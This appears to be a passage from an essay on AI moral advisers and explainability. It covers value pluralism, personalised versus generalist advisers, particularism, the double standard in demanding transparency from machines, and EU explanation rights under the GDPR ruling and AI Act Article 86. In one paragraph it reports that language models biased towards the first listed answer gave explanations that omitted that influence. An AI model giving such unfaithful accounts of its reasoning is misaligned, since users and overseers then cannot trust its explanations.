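Pluralism is controversial. Utilitarians measure every action by a single value, such as how far it satisfies people's preferences, so they think every apparent conflict has an answer in principle. The computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends a theory of this kind for AI. Queloz replies that our moral ideas come from a jumble of historical traditions, and that anyone who thinks they form a neat system must explain how they came to form one. A utilitarian could answer that people's early beliefs about motion were also a jumble, yet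 physics turned out to be orderly. Queloz thinks the crucial difference is that the sciences describe one material world, which keeps their truths consistent, whereas ethics has no such world to describe. This is one of the oldest disputes in moral philosophy, and research on AI is unlikely to settle it.

The danger with AI advice is that its explanations may be tidier than the truth. An AI adviser might tell Tom to criticise the novel "because honesty comes first". This explanation is principled and simple, and Tom could easily apply it to other cases. If pluralists are right, it is also false, because honesty doesn't always come first. Training the adviser to be consistent could make matters worse, since it could easily remove the conflict between honesty and kindness by no longer mentioning one of them. Users may not notice. In an experiment that Queloz cites, people rated GPT-4o's advice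 as more moral and trustworthy than that of *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column, but such ratings only measure how convincing the advice is.

When someone enters a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, a model called Kaleido generates 100 considerations and discards the irrelevant and repeated ones. It scores each of the rest for relevance, classifies it as supporting or opposing the action, and writes a short rationale. These considerations explain the difficulty of Tom's choice better than a single principle would. But Kaleido was trained on examples from GPT-4, so its scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value rather than how much that value matters to Tom.

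### General and personal advisers

Queloz argues that a person can't completely hand over a decision, even to an excellent adviser. Suppose a student is choosing between philosophy and consulting, and an AI model lists every reason for and against each career and recommends philosophy. She still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice "hard" if each option is better in some respects, neither is better overall, and they aren't equal enough to settle by tossing a coin. The answer then depends partly on what matters most to the student, which she may discover only by deciding. If values conflict as much as pluralists think, people face many hard choices.

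Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues against training an adviser on the student's own values, though the preceding point might seem to favour it. As Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise her concern in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, a personalised adviser extrapolates conservatively from what its user already values, and so leaves less room for moral development. She prefers a generalist adviser that exposes people to competing views.

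Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, takes up her case against personalised advisers but argues that the disorder of values also limits generalist advisers. His earlier paper suggests this is because a generalist can describe the considerations on each side, but only the student can judge how important they are to her.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends personalised advisers. A generic adviser with built-in utilitarian values would keep giving utilitarian answers however much its user changed. A personalised adviser must instead decide whether to keep its user to her original values or follow each change. A vegetarian who wants to eat the meat dish a generous host has offered her may be weakening or may have changed her mind. Lang proposes an adviser that reasons with the user and asks about mismatches between her values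 and her behaviour.

Lang and Leuenberger disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The generic adviser that Lang criticises promotes a single outlook, while the generalist that Leuenberger prefers presents several. A personalised adviser that challenged its user, as Lang wants, would also answer part of Leuenberger's objection.

An adviser can present each moral view systematically without implying that the views are all compatible. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed a prototype, CONSIDER, that argues for a coherent view opposed to the user's own on divisive issues such as abortion. It aims to help the user understand more clearly what she values, rather than to persuade her or move her towards the middle.

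### Judgment without principles

Pluralists can accept that honesty always counts in favour of an action, even when something else outweighs it, but moral particularists reject this. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that good moral judgment doesn't depend on principles, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but it is no reason to do so if the lender stole the book from a library.

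The borrower can point to the theft, which makes sense of the change. This differs from the case of the lender with the coin-toss table, though the two may sound alike. That lender's system counted savings in favour of some applicants and against others, and nobody could point to anything about the applicants that would make savings good in one case and bad in another.

So a particularist can give a true explanation of a judgment by identifying the facts that mattered and the circumstances that made them matter. That explanation is a weaker guide to other cases than a principle would be. Defenders of principles reply that the book example only reveals a better principle, such as "return things to their rightful owners". Particularists expect that principle to have exceptions too, since nobody should return a gun to an owner who is about to shoot someone. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected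 in 2000 that particularists would be hard to trust, because others couldn't count on them to keep their promises.

If Dancy is right, moral judgment is more like a skill than knowledge of a theory, and people could lose it without practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss this risk of "deskilling" from machines that give moral advice. The risk would be smaller if the machine pointed out relevant features of the situation and left the verdict to the user.

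Courts and banks should be systematic even if pluralism or particularism is true. They can adopt a rule and apply it evenly without claiming that it is part of morality itself. They have practical reasons to do so, since people need to know in advance what will count against them and to check afterwards whether it did. A recidivism predictor therefore needs principles, even if Tom can decide what to tell his friend without any.

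### The charge of a double standard

People are inconsistent and often explain themselves badly, yet we trust them with important decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues worry that we expect more transparency from machines than people can provide.

Good evidence supports the comparison. In a study reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. The language models that Turpin and colleagues biased towards the first answer in a list also failed to mention position when they explained their choices.

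Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an AI system's decisions should come with the kind of explanation people give each other, which cites reasons and goals. They see less use in describing how the system works internally.

The philosopher Alex John London makes a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises people's moods. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, it can be more important to verify that something works than to explain how. This supports using a breast cancer detector that does well in careful trials, even if nobody can explain its scores. It gives less support to using recidivism predictors, because no later event can show that a bail decision was fair the way a biopsy can show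 that the detector was right.

A common reply to the charge is that nobody can hold a language model accountable the way they can a person. If a bank clerk refuses a loan because of low income, his manager can ask why he approved someone who earned less, and he may lose his job if he has no answer. When a model makes the decision, the bank has to answer for it, so the bank needs evidence about how the model decides. That evidence could come from tests as well as from the model's own explanations.

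Scale also matters. If clerks have different prejudices, an applicant who meets an unfair one may do better with the next. A model that marks down everyone from a certain postcode will do so at every bank that uses it. But a widely used model is also easier to check than a person. A tester can't get a judge to decide the same case 50 times under different names, but can do this with a model in minutes. It is reasonable to ask for more consistency where it is so easy to measure.

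Finally, people can rely on a shared background when they explain themselves, since, as Queloz observes, people in the same role share concepts, interests and assumptions. If a nurse says that a patient "looks unwell", other nurses know roughly what she means and when she would say it again. A network may behave in ways that nobody would guess, like the one that did much worse in Lake and Baroni's colour language when the held-out colour was yellow. The same short reason is therefore a poorer guide to a network's next decision than to a nurse's, unless tests have shown that the network's decisions follow it.

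These replies justify asking more of machines in some respects, but not demanding a complete account of how they work. They also create a difficulty for Zerilli and colleagues' proposal, because people can use an explanation that cites reasons and goals only if the system behaves more or less as those reasons imply. The proposal would spare developers from describing every connection in the network, but it still requires the network's behavior to be somewhat systematic.

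### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means (case C-203/22).

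The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

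The ruling requires only that the explanation be true and understandable, although the word "principles" may suggest that the system itself has to be principled. The lender with the coin-toss table could arguably comply by telling an applicant that a coin toss had settled the decision for her set of answers, and which single changes would have led to an approval. She would then have strong grounds for challenging the decision, which is part of the purpose of the right. A lender whose model decided by postcode would not comply if it told her that her income was too low, even if it told everyone the same thing.

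Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, even if a human makes the final choice. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Covered systems include those that assess creditworthiness and many that help police or courts assess people. Article 86 might cover a mathematics tutor that grades pupils, but not an ordinary companion chatbot. A breast cancer detector generally falls under the Act's separate rules for medical devices, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

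Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems are in another chapter, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Such a postponement would not change Article 86's date, but it would make it doubtful how far anyone could rely on the article in the meantime.

Like the Court's ruling, Article 86 requires a true account of one decision and doesn't require the system to be systematic. Rules against discrimination may forbid some kinds of unequal treatment, but an applicant would usually need to know how the system had decided other people's cases to discover such treatment.
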